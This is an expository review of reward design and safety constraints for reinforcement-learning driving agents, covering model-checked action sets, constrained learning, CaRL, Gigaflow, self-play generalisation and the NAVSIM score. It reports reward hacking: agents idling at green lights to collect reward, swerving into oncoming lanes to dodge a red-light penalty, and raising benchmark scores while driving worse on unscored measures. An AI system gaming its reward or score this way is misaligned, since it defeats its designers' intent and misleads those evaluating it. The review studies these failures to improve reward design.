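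The planner still combines these costs in a hand-weighted sum. But the weights cannot trade safety for speed, because the planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. Since the network never has to learn to avoid rare accidents, its reward doesn't need an enormous penalty for them.

The test scenario was a double merge, where cars join from both sides and many need to cross to the other side within a short distance. An episode took about 250 steps. To make learning easier, the team divided each decision into a series of small choices: whether to change lanes, whether to go now or edge towards the lane marking, whether to speed up, and how to treat each vehicle in turn. A person can also tell from these choices, but not from a steering angle, that the car is set to give way to the lorry and go ahead of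 the van.

The network first imitated human drivers and then improved through ten rounds of self-play. The team used proprietary software and described the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They reported no collision rates or comparisons with other methods.

They also claim that the division always ensures safety. This is too strong, because the planner relies on predictions of where other vehicles will go, which can be wrong. Each path in the test also covered only one second. At the scenario's speed of about 60 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop, so a path with no collision in the next second can still make a later collision unavoidable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the same three researchers proposed a year later, addresses this by requiring a safe distance in advance.

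### Choosing only among acceptable actions

The constraint can also apply to the agent's actions, without a separate planner. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

Before training, a model checker calculates for every state and action the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision. It works backwards from the goal:

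P(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of (probability of s′ × best P available in s′)

An action is acceptable if this probability is above 0.9999. The agent may choose only acceptable actions, both during and after training. If there are none, it takes the safest action available. The reward then only has to encourage the car to cross quickly.

The team compared four policies in 10,000 simulated crossings each:

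| Policy | Pedestrian: collisions | Steps | Car: collisions | Steps | Both: collisions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of acceptable actions | 0% | 77 | 0% | 76 | 0% | 87 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% | 42 | 2.18% | 27 | 3.62% | 42 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.63% | 23 | 0.20% | 15 | 0.96% | 22 |
| Learning with acceptable actions | 0% | 17 | 0% | 22 | 0% | 28 |

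The most informative result is from the random policy, which had learned nothing but still had no collisions under the constraint. The constraint alone therefore accounts for the safety, and learning accounts for the speed. The constrained agent also had no collisions during training.

For the ordinary agent, the team tried collision penalties between 1 and 5 points, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed in a reasonable time. With a penalty of 5, the car did not move. This is direct evidence that heavy penalties can stop a car from moving, a risk the audit had discussed without an experiment.

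The guarantee for a whole crossing is weaker than the 0.9999 threshold, because the checker assumes that the car will always take the safest action after the current one. The agent instead picks another acceptable action at the next step, and could accept a risk of almost one in 10,000 each time. Over the 28 steps of an average crossing, these risks could add up to about 0.28 per cent. The car had no collisions in 10,000 drives, which is reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

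### Limits that the agent learns to respect

Model checking needs a model. *Constrained reinforcement learning* usually does without one and lets the agent learn to stay within a limit. The designer sets a maximum for some average cost, such as one collision per 100 drives, and the agent maximises its return subject to that limit. A common method subtracts a penalty λ for each collision and adjusts it after every batch of drives:

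new λ = old λ + η × (collision rate − limit)

Here η controls how fast the penalty λ changes, and λ never falls below zero. If the collision rate is 3 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent and η is 50, the penalty rises by 1. Once the rate drops below the limit, the penalty shrinks. A regulator can debate a limit of one collision per 100 drives much more easily than a penalty weight of 37.

But the limit applies to an average, so it doesn't forbid any particular collision, and the agent may exceed it throughout training. The penalty also rises fastest early in training, when the agent crashes often, and this could teach it to stay parked. Very rare accidents are still a problem, because the agent needs about a million drives to find out whether its accident rate is above one in a million. The method is better suited to frequent costs, such as harsh braking or straying out of the lane.

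More recent work on hard limits still tends to use a model. Gu's model checker from 2024 restricts the agent to safe actions, much as Bouton's method does. Berducci and colleagues describe a planner that enforces ranked rules with *control barrier functions*, formulas that limit steering and acceleration so the car cannot leave a safe region. They point out that the planner assumes perfect knowledge of how the car and its surroundings behave.

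### Caution and wrong models

Hard limits can slow a car down. In Bouton and colleagues' tests, the constrained agent needed 52 per cent more steps than the ordinary agent when it met another car, and 28 per cent more when it met a car and a pedestrian. It was faster than the ordinary agent when it met only a pedestrian.

A strict safety rule becomes more restrictive as uncertainty grows. If a pedestrian might step off the pavement 2 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) or less. A rule that permits no risk would hold every car to that speed beside every occupied pavement. Bouton and colleagues use a probability threshold because every available action may violate a strict rule. Choosing the threshold still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, but the decision is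 stated as an explicit number instead of being a by-product of weights.

A larger model also takes much longer to check. The team divided positions into 2-metre cells and speeds into similar steps, which gave 204 states for the car, 793 for the other vehicle and 145 for the pedestrian, or more than 23 million combinations. They therefore solved the problem separately for the other vehicle and the pedestrian, and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both solutions. This ignores how the two affect each other. For example, the other driver might stop for the pedestrian and leave a gap that the car could use.

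The most serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only what the model contains. Bouton and colleagues warn that the model has to be conservative, but the traffic in their tests followed the same assumptions as the checker. Their pedestrians walk at up to 2 metres per second, so someone running at 4 metres per second would cover twice the distance the checker allows for. When no action passes both checks, their car brakes hard, which they describe as always safe in this scenario, where no vehicle was following the car.

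## The case for a simple outcome reward

Potential-based hints and hard limits keep expert knowledge out of the objective, but experts still have to supply that knowledge. Other researchers argue that an agent with enough training needs very little of it. They say that rewarding an agent for how closely it matches an expert's idea of good driving stops it from ever driving better than the expert. They would rather reward the result and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

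*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a simple outcome reward. Its agent, also called CaRL, drives in CARLA and nuPlan. The agent takes in a bird's-eye map and outputs control commands. The map gives the exact positions and speeds of other road users, so the results don't depend on perception.

### Paying for distance along the route

The reward at each time step is

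r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route offers 100 points. Each p is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1, which stays at 1 unless the car breaks the rule it represents. T is a small penalty for a collision or a red-light violation. Major infractions also end the drive, so the car can earn nothing more. These are the CARLA settings:

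| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Drives on the pavement or in a lane for oncoming traffic | Factor of 0 |
| Strays from the lane centre, outside junctions | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Exceeds the speed limit | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Is on course to collide within a second | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Exceeds some of six comfort limits | Factor of 1 − 0.5 × (number exceeded)/6 for the next 500 steps |
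| Collides or runs a red light | Drive ends, T = 1 |
| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays over 30 metres from the route or stands still for over 90 seconds | Drive ends, T = 0 |

At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.39 metres in a tenth of a second. On a one-kilometre route, that is 0.139 per cent of the distance, so the step earns 0.139 points. If the speed limit is 50 and the car drives at 54, it covers 1.5 metres, but the speeding factor is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5:

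0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 points

If the car also exceeds two of the six comfort limits, a second factor of 0.83 reduces the reward to about 0.063. Speeding lowers the total reward even when time is short, because each extra kilometre per hour removes an eighth of the reward and adds only a fiftieth to the distance. The car can't make up the loss later, because it earns the reward for each metre of the route only once.

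### Crashes, obstacles and patience

This reward fails one of the audit's main tests. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car gets none. A car that crashes ten metres before the end of a one-kilometre route loses only 2 points. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty T small so that a policy early in training does not lose points by setting off.

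The reward works better when an obstacle permanently blocks the road. Driving into the obstacle subtracts a point, while waiting subtracts nothing, and the drive ends without a penalty after 90 seconds.

The reward also ranks avoiding a collision above the soft rules. If a car can avoid a crash only by swerving into the opposite lane, swerving loses at most the reward for the rest of the route, while crashing loses all of that plus one point, so swerving is always better. Advocates of rulebooks want the same priority, which here follows from multiplying the soft penalties and ending the drive after a crash. Both sides therefore agree in rejecting plain addition.

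Safety does not rank above progress, however. The formula includes no bonus for arriving early because the team relies on the discount factor to create urgency. Their factor is 0.99 per step, with ten steps per second. At 10 metres per second on a one-kilometre route, a car earns 0.1 points per step, and the discounted total for a long stretch of driving is about 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. If the car first waits ten seconds for a gap in traffic, the 10 points shrink to 3.66. If it goes at once, with a probability p of an immediate collision, it can expect

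10 × (1 − p) − 1 × p

This is more than 3.66 whenever p is below 0.58, so an agent that maximised the discounted return exactly would accept a crash risk of almost 58% to save ten seconds. The trained agent seems to take far less risk, perhaps because a much shorter delay is usually enough to avoid a collision.

### Waiting at a green light

The main baseline in these experiments is Roach, a popular 2021 reinforcement-learning agent for CARLA. Its reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction, and hand-written rules calculate the desired values.

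The agent inherits the weaknesses of those rules. It learns to drive at no more than 6 metres per second. A route planner chooses the car's lane in advance, and a training drive ends if the car moves 3.5 metres away from that lane. The car therefore has to change lanes at fixed places, regardless of traffic. On a motorway, it may have to stop and wait for a gap, but it often fails to stop and hits another vehicle.

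The speed term also has a loophole. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and matching the desired speed earns one point per tenth of a second. A car that never moves earns 300 of the 350 points available per cycle, with no risk of driving into anything. A car early in training that sets off and crashes after ten seconds earns at most 100.

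Jaeger and colleagues observed this exploit after about 2 million training steps, when the agent waited at a green light to collect the reward for standing at the next red. Many agents eventually learned to drive on, but even fully trained ones slowed down as they approached a green light, in one example from 4 to 3 metres per second, and accelerated again after passing it. The team presume that the agents were trying to catch the next red light. CaRL's reward removes this incentive because a stationary car makes no progress and the route offers only 100 points in total.

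### Mini-batches and local optima

Simple rewards have had a poor reputation for training agents to drive in busy traffic because they give little guidance. The team's first comparison seemed to confirm this. They trained agents with each reward and tested them on 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Each result averages five training runs.

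| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A *mini-batch* is the set of recorded steps from which the algorithm calculates one adjustment to the network. With the usual 256 steps, the Roach reward scored 13 points higher than the simple reward. With 1,024, the Roach reward's score fell sharply and the simple reward scored higher.

The team hypothesizes that larger mini-batches can leave an agent stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that any small change makes worse although a very different policy would be better. Standing still is a local optimum under the Roach reward. A stationary car keeps its rewards for position and direction and loses only some of the speed reward, while a clumsy attempt to drive puts all three at risk. Small mini-batches give noisy adjustments, which can move the agent away from a local optimum. Larger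 ones average out the noise, so the agent may stay there. Standing still earns nothing under CaRL's reward, so the agent doesn't face this problem.

The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the Roach agent was slow to learn rather than stuck. The team enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as many steps between rounds of adjustments. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, as their settings suggest, the network received only a quarter as many adjustments. By the end of training, the Roach agent had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. A longer run would help show whether it was still learning. Performance with the simple reward did improve despite the same reduction in adjustments, which still counts in its favour.

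At each reward's better setting, the scores are 38 and 34, a small gap given standard deviations of 3 and 7 points across runs. The simple reward's main advantage is that it works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators collect experience in parallel.

### From 10 million to 300 million steps

Jaeger and colleagues used this advantage to train on 300 million steps, with mini-batches of 16,384. Training took a week on one server with eight GPUs. The driving score rose from 31 to 64.

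The starting score was 31 rather than 38 mainly because the team had changed what the agent sees. Earlier versions had the planned route drawn on their map and followed it closely, even where the reward let them choose another lane, so they were again getting expert advice, this time through the input. The team therefore drew the route only inside junctions and extended the view ahead from 30 to 78 metres. Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the agent took more wrong turns and route completion fell from 94 to 63 per cent. Longer training raised route completion to 82 per cent.

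| Planner | Type | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

The 42-point lead over Roach overstates the effect of the reward. The table gives Roach's score with its original training settings, and the team's better settings had already raised that score to 34. CaRL also trained on 30 times as much experience. Nobody tried the Roach reward at that scale, but its performance collapsed with larger mini-batches, which suggests it would have done poorly.

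The rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still did best, but only it had access to the type and exact settings of each upcoming dangerous situation. It also has special rules for some of these situations. This works for CARLA's short list of situations but would be unrealistic on a real road. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster than PDM-Lite on average but hit other vehicles about twice as often. Its typical failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by a car that ran a red light.

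### The expert knowledge that remains

CaRL describes its reward as specifying what to do and not how to do it, in line with the textbook advice that Knox and colleagues repeat. The table of penalties shows that this is only partly true, since someone had to choose the 8 km/h margin, the factor of 0.5 and the 500 steps for which some penalties last.

The factor for staying near the lane centre is a clear example of shaping. The team included it because agents trained without it drove anywhere on the road, ignoring lanes. Unlike Roach's reward, the simple reward has no hand-written planner behind it, but it still builds in a good deal of guidance about how to drive.

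The nuPlan version needed an additional reward term. Its scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that completes its route early has no reason to avoid a crash in the time left. The first agents drove aggressively, so the team added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step and scaled the original reward down to 40 per cent. A car that survives all 150 steps receives 60 points for surviving and at most 40 for progress.

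| Planner | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned to the benchmark | 93.9 | 93.1 |

With this reward, CaRL beat the best earlier planner that relied on learning alone. Its lead was large in reactive traffic, but that comparison favored CaRL because half of its training scenes used the same car-following rule as the test, while the imitation planners learned from recordings.

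The result in the last row complicates the argument against adding reward terms together. For the tuned version, the team added progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, using the benchmark's own weights, instead of multiplying progress by penalty factors. They also doubled the training to a billion steps, so the reward may not be the only reason for the higher score.

In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same additive reward made agents worse, because a parked car scores well on speed, comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan, cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so an agent can hardly avoid driving. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the additive version only for maximising the nuPlan score. Their results suggest that an additive reward can work well if the training conditions keep the agent away from bad local optima, such as staying parked. Advocates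 of rulebooks object to additive rewards more broadly.

### Gigaflow's randomised weights

Self-play makes it possible to test simple rewards with far more experience. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, the Apple system whose low incident rate others have found hard to reproduce. It trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in under ten days, again on a single server with eight graphics processors. One policy, trained without any human driving data, beat the best specialised planners on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic.

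The reward is a sum of nine terms, though the team call it minimalistic. The terms cover goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane keeping, speed, reversing, stop lines and time. Unusually, the policy takes randomly chosen weights as inputs, a method called *reward conditioning* that Sisask and colleagues later adopted. The collision weight, for instance, ranges from 0 to 3. Drivers cannot see each other's weights, so the policy also has to cope with reckless drivers. The engineers choose a cautious setting after training.

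Jaeger and colleagues object that learning so many driving styles may be wasteful. Gigaflow needed a trillion steps, about a thousand times as many as the tuned CaRL agent, for a similar nuPlan score. The step counts aren't fully comparable, since Gigaflow's total includes a step for every vehicle in the scene and Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

Gigaflow's results weaken the audit's inference that reward weights show how much risk is acceptable. The trained agents drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, even though their reward equated one crash with four goals reached. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and at the most cautious setting a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 points. An agent skilled enough to reach its goals safely gains nothing by crashing, so the exact penalty hardly matters.

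Sisask and colleagues found something similar in Tartu. Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so was very low, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. The size of a penalty matters most when an agent cannot avoid the risk, or can avoid it only by giving up a lot of progress.

However, the distance between incidents was measured under favourable conditions. All 50 cars in each test world were copies of the same policy with cautious settings, and the team had removed the random disturbances used in training. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, who share the road with people who drive differently from them.

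Even this system depends on careful design to make agents patient. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If a car expects 4 points from the rest of its drive, waiting 10 seconds at a red light lowers that value by 0.13 points, while running the light subtracts up to 1 point. A two-minute wait would lower it by 1.3 points, making it better to run the light. The team therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. They report that the agents also wait at the longer red lights in some benchmarks, apparently because they react to the light without working out how long it will last.

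### A hundred billion steps and unfamiliar traffic

The agents in Gigaflow's long test met only copies of themselves. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when the other drivers are different. They trained agents by self-play for 100 billion steps with two rewards. The simple one covers reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one adds terms for comfort, lane keeping and speed. It closely follows Gigaflow's reward, which Gigaflow's developers call minimalistic, but its weights are fixed.

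The simple-reward and complex-reward agents both rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple-reward agent's rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high, and further training brought no steady improvement. The complex-reward agent had the same problem, with an even larger gap. The agents adapted too closely to their training partners under both rewards.

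The team also scored the simple-reward agent in 1,000 highly interactive scenes and 1,000 random ones from Waymo's recordings. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. PDM, a rule-based planner, is a useful comparison because it does not learn from traffic.

| Other vehicles | Learned agent, interactive | PDM, interactive | Learned agent, random | PDM, random |
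|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the learned agent | 59.5 | 29.1 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| Car-following rule | 46.7 | 24.0 | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Replayed human driving | 38.8 | 20.6 | 53.1 | 56.7 |

In the interactive scenes, the learned agent's score fell by 22 per cent when the car-following rule replaced copies of itself, and by 35 per cent with replayed traffic. PDM's score fell by 17 and 29 per cent respectively, so much of the agent's drop probably reflects traffic that is harder for any planner. The collision rates are better evidence that the agent had overfitted to its partners. Even in unfamiliar traffic, the agent did much better than PDM in the interactive scenes, where a car often has to negotiate its way through.

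The simple reward produced a poor driving style, as one would expect, because it ignores style. On nuPlan's standard test, a simple-reward agent trained on nuPlan maps scored 67.2 overall and 39.2 for comfort. On a harder set of nuPlan scenes, it scored 61.3 for driving in the right direction, compared with 100 for PDM. CaRL scored 90.6 on the standard test, which suggests that its reward factors for comfort, speed and lane position help considerably, although CaRL also trained in the benchmark's own traffic.

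Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning a compelling solution to the overfitting, but point out that someone must then choose the range of weights. They did not report a matching test of whether their conditioned agents generalise better. Cautious settings also did not always reduce collisions. Among cars that followed the car-following rule, an agent with cautious settings collided slightly more often than one with normal settings, perhaps because it hesitated in dense traffic.

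A hybrid of the two planners uses PDM whenever PDM can find an acceptable path and the learned agent when it can't. It scored 92.5 on nuPlan's standard test and beat both PDM and the learned agent alone in nearly all the Waymo comparisons.

### Which traffic rules emerge

The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it cannot show whether agents learn to obey them. The Tartu study can, because Sisask and colleagues built traffic situations on their map of the city and recorded what their better policy did. Their reward penalizes crossing a red light's stop line but does not cover giving way, stop signs or pedestrian crossings.

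The agents still learned to follow some traffic rules. In 127 of 128 situations where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time, but before left turns it often did so only one to three seconds in advance. In another 63 situations, a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if neither had slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the agents, the result changed in only one of the 63 situations.

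The car treated pedestrians inconsistently. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39 per cent of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind them in 71 per cent, and drove in front of them in 15 per cent.

In CARLA, the policies often ran stop signs. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations the team watched, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The other 14 per cent were dangerous. The team had left out a reward for stopping because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, where a car need not stop if the road is clear.

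Running a red light did incur a penalty, but the policy learned to avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving past the end of the stop line, which spans only the lanes that enter the junction. This reward hacking accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected. Most of the others occurred when the light turned red after a car had crossed the line but before it had fully entered the junction, which is a violation in CARLA but incurred no penalty in training.

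Gigaflow used what seems to be a very similar penalty but ran very few red lights, and the Tartu team cannot explain the difference. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were not trained on CARLA's maps, so greater scale might remove some of these failures. But scale would not create an incentive to stop at an empty junction if the reward is the same whether or not the car stops.

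### Rules that no outcome term measures

Breaking the rules that emerged in Tartu tends to cause a crash or a missed waypoint. But the reward does not favour the human convention for who gives way at a junction over its opposite. Two copies of one policy can avoid each other even if the car on the main road always yields, as long as both behave consistently. This fails when one of the cars has a human driver who expects to have priority, and a self-play score cannot reveal this problem in advance.

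Supporters of outcome rewards can reasonably reply that obeying the law is itself an outcome, which Knox and colleagues include in their list, so designers can measure it. CaRL's reward does this in CARLA by ending the drive at a red-light or stop-sign violation. *TerraZero*, a self-play system from Applied Intuition, penalises each violation of the main driving rules and can also stop or remove the offending vehicle. Its developers report that it is the first fully learned policy to lead on both nuPlan's standard test and the harder set.

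But anyone who gives this reply concedes much of what advocates of rulebooks want. Someone has to decide which rules to include and define each violation precisely enough for software to detect it. The Tartu team could close the loophole by penalising a car for entering a junction on red rather than for crossing the line, but they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way. A rulebook would have the same problem, since it also needs a violation score for that rule.

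A reward based only on the outcomes a benchmark scores will omit whatever the benchmark omits. CARLA's score penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's doesn't count it. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues dropped their penalties for running red lights and stop signs, partly because the score doesn't include these violations. An agent trained this way can earn a full reward while running red lights, and its nuPlan score won't reflect the violations.

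Human driving data might supply the conventions that are hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues suggest combining self-play with such data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving to reward agents for human-like behaviour during self-play, because agents that only maximise a reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. However, recorded drivers don't always follow traffic law. In the nuPlan recordings, they regularly appear to cross red lights and stop lines, and while some of these violations are labelling errors, others are real.

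## Rule-based and learned scores in current driving models

Many current driving models learn conventions by imitating recordings of human drivers, and developers then refine the models in a second stage called *post-training*. Imitation training scores a plan by its distance from the path the human took. This measure is crude because two plans can be equally far from that path even if one brakes hard for no reason and the other is smooth.

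Yang and colleagues sort post-training methods into four families. In distillation, the model copies a stronger teacher. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of plans, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it proposes plans and receives a reward for each. Test-time refinement leaves the model unchanged and picks the best of several plans it proposes. The reward in reinforcement learning usually comes from a benchmark's scoring rules, a second network trained to score driving, or a mixture of the two.

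### Comparing plans for the same scene

Most of this work uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method from the training of language models. For each recorded scene, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of plans, such as 16.
2. A scoring program gives each plan a reward R.
3. The algorithm calculates each plan's advantage, A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.
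4. It adjusts the network so that plans with a positive advantage become more likely and plans with a negative one less likely.
5. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for moving far from the version that imitated humans.

If four plans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The advantages are then 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70. GRPO uses the group average in place of PPO's value function, so it needs no second network to estimate returns.

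Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they are +1 and −1 in a group of two plans that score 0.90 and 0.89, just as they are when the plans score 0.90 and 0. A scene in which the worse plan is slightly slow therefore influences the network as much as one in which the worse plan crashes.

If all the plans in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. This happens often, because a model that has imitated one human path per scene tends to propose near-copies of it. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem using a score based on human ratings. For four existing models, the best of 128 sampled plans scored below the recorded human drive, which averaged 8.13. The team then had their own model sample plans for eight intentions, such as turning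 left or slowing down, and the best of 128 plans averaged 9.14. For GRPO, they sample two plans per intention, so that each group of 16 contains different manoeuvres.

### The NAVSIM score

The most common benchmark reward comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), which draws its scenes from the nuPlan recordings. The model receives sensor data up to one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then follows the plan to the end, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model never gets a chance to react, so Yang and colleagues count this as open-loop testing. The score is

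no collision × on road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

- *No collision* is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- *On road* is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- *Progress* is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner could cover safely. It cannot exceed 1.
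- *Time to collision* is 0 if the car ever comes within a set number of seconds of a collision at its current speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- *Comfort* is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits, and otherwise 0.

Here are the scores of four made-up plans:

| Plan | No collision | On road | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and slow | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
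| Fast, leaves the road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast, dangerously close to a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stands still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

This score passes the parked-car test that seven of the nine rewards in the audit failed, because standing still earns 0.58 and hitting another vehicle earns nothing. The multiplied rules can reduce the whole score to zero, so no amount of progress can make up for leaving the road. The part inside the brackets is an ordinary weighted sum, though, so full progress with a near miss earns the same 0.58 as not moving. *NAVSIM* defends the weights by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights.

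The vetoes are also weaker when the outcome is uncertain. A plan that makes full progress but has a probability p of hitting someone has an expected score of 1 − p, which is higher than the safe, slow plan's score whenever p is below 1/6. Veer and colleagues' ranked reward has the same weakness, as does any reward with a finite penalty for a crash.

A second version of the score adds driving direction and traffic lights to the rules that are multiplied, and lane keeping and another comfort measure to the terms that are averaged. According to *Vault* (2026), which gives both formulas, this version also drops some penalties if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in that scene. This protects models from labelling errors, but it also excuses a model for running a red light when the human driver really ran it too.

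### What the score leaves out

The first version of the NAVSIM score does not account for driving direction, just as nuPlan's score does not account for red lights. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on every scored property, except that one plan in each pair drove against traffic. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the mean scores of the two groups differed by about 0.00002.

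They then compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. In this table, jitter measures how much a plan's heading wobbles, and the other columns are percentages.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
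| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Both ReCogDrive models improved their scores but did worse on all three measures that the score leaves out. NoRD improved on every measure, probably because it started from a much lower level. So performance on a measure can get worse when the score leaves it out, but it doesn't always.

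The comfort term in the score rarely separates one plan from another, because only 0.14 per cent of the evaluated plans failed it. It is almost always 1, so it adds about 0.17 to the score of nearly every safe plan, and this cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average. Failures are rare partly because the benchmark measures comfort after the simulated controller has smoothed the motion. When Zhu and colleagues removed more than 70 per cent of the jitter from one model's plans, the average score changed by less than 0.01.

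The planner in *FlowR2A* (2026) takes a target score as an input, which gives an unusually direct view of what the score encourages:

| Requested score | Progress | Time to collision | No collision | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.95 | 85.1 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 90.3 |
| 1.00 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 98.0 | 89.6 |

Requesting a higher score produces faster and less safe driving. Requesting a perfect score even led to a lower actual score than requesting 0.95. The developers also found errors in the benchmark's labels. Small gaps between neighbouring areas on the map sometimes make the benchmark wrongly classify a car as off the road. The result of that rule is multiplied by the rest of the score, so this error can reduce a good plan's score to zero.

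The obvious remedy is to add the missing rules, and some evidence suggests that this works. When one planner searched for high-scoring plans under the second version, which includes a rule on direction, its compliance with that rule rose slightly instead of falling. But designers can add only the rules they know are missing. *AXE* (2026), a report on a planner for a simulation contest, warns that the planner can drive through red lights because its training labels don't include them, and that its rides may be rough because comfort plays no part in its choice of trajectory.

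### High-scoring plans and bad drives

Even a complete set of rules would not help if the program used them to score the wrong trajectory. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a released planner to a new car and city. They first trained it to imitate local human driving, then used reinforcement learning with an extended NAVSIM score that includes stop signs and pedestrian crossings. In one version, the reward scored each planned trajectory in full. In another, HA-RL, it scored the drive that results when the car follows only the start of each plan.

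| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions | Excess speed at the start of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.18 m/s |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.64 m/s |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.70 m/s |
| Imitation, then HA-RL | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | −0.07 m/s |

The trajectory reward produced the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop driving. The last column shows why. The car follows each plan for about half a second before replanning. After imitation training, the first part of a plan was typically 0.64 metres per second faster than the car's current speed, so each new plan started from a higher speed. An excess of 0.7 metres per second, repeated seven times without correction, would add almost 5 metres per second in under four seconds.

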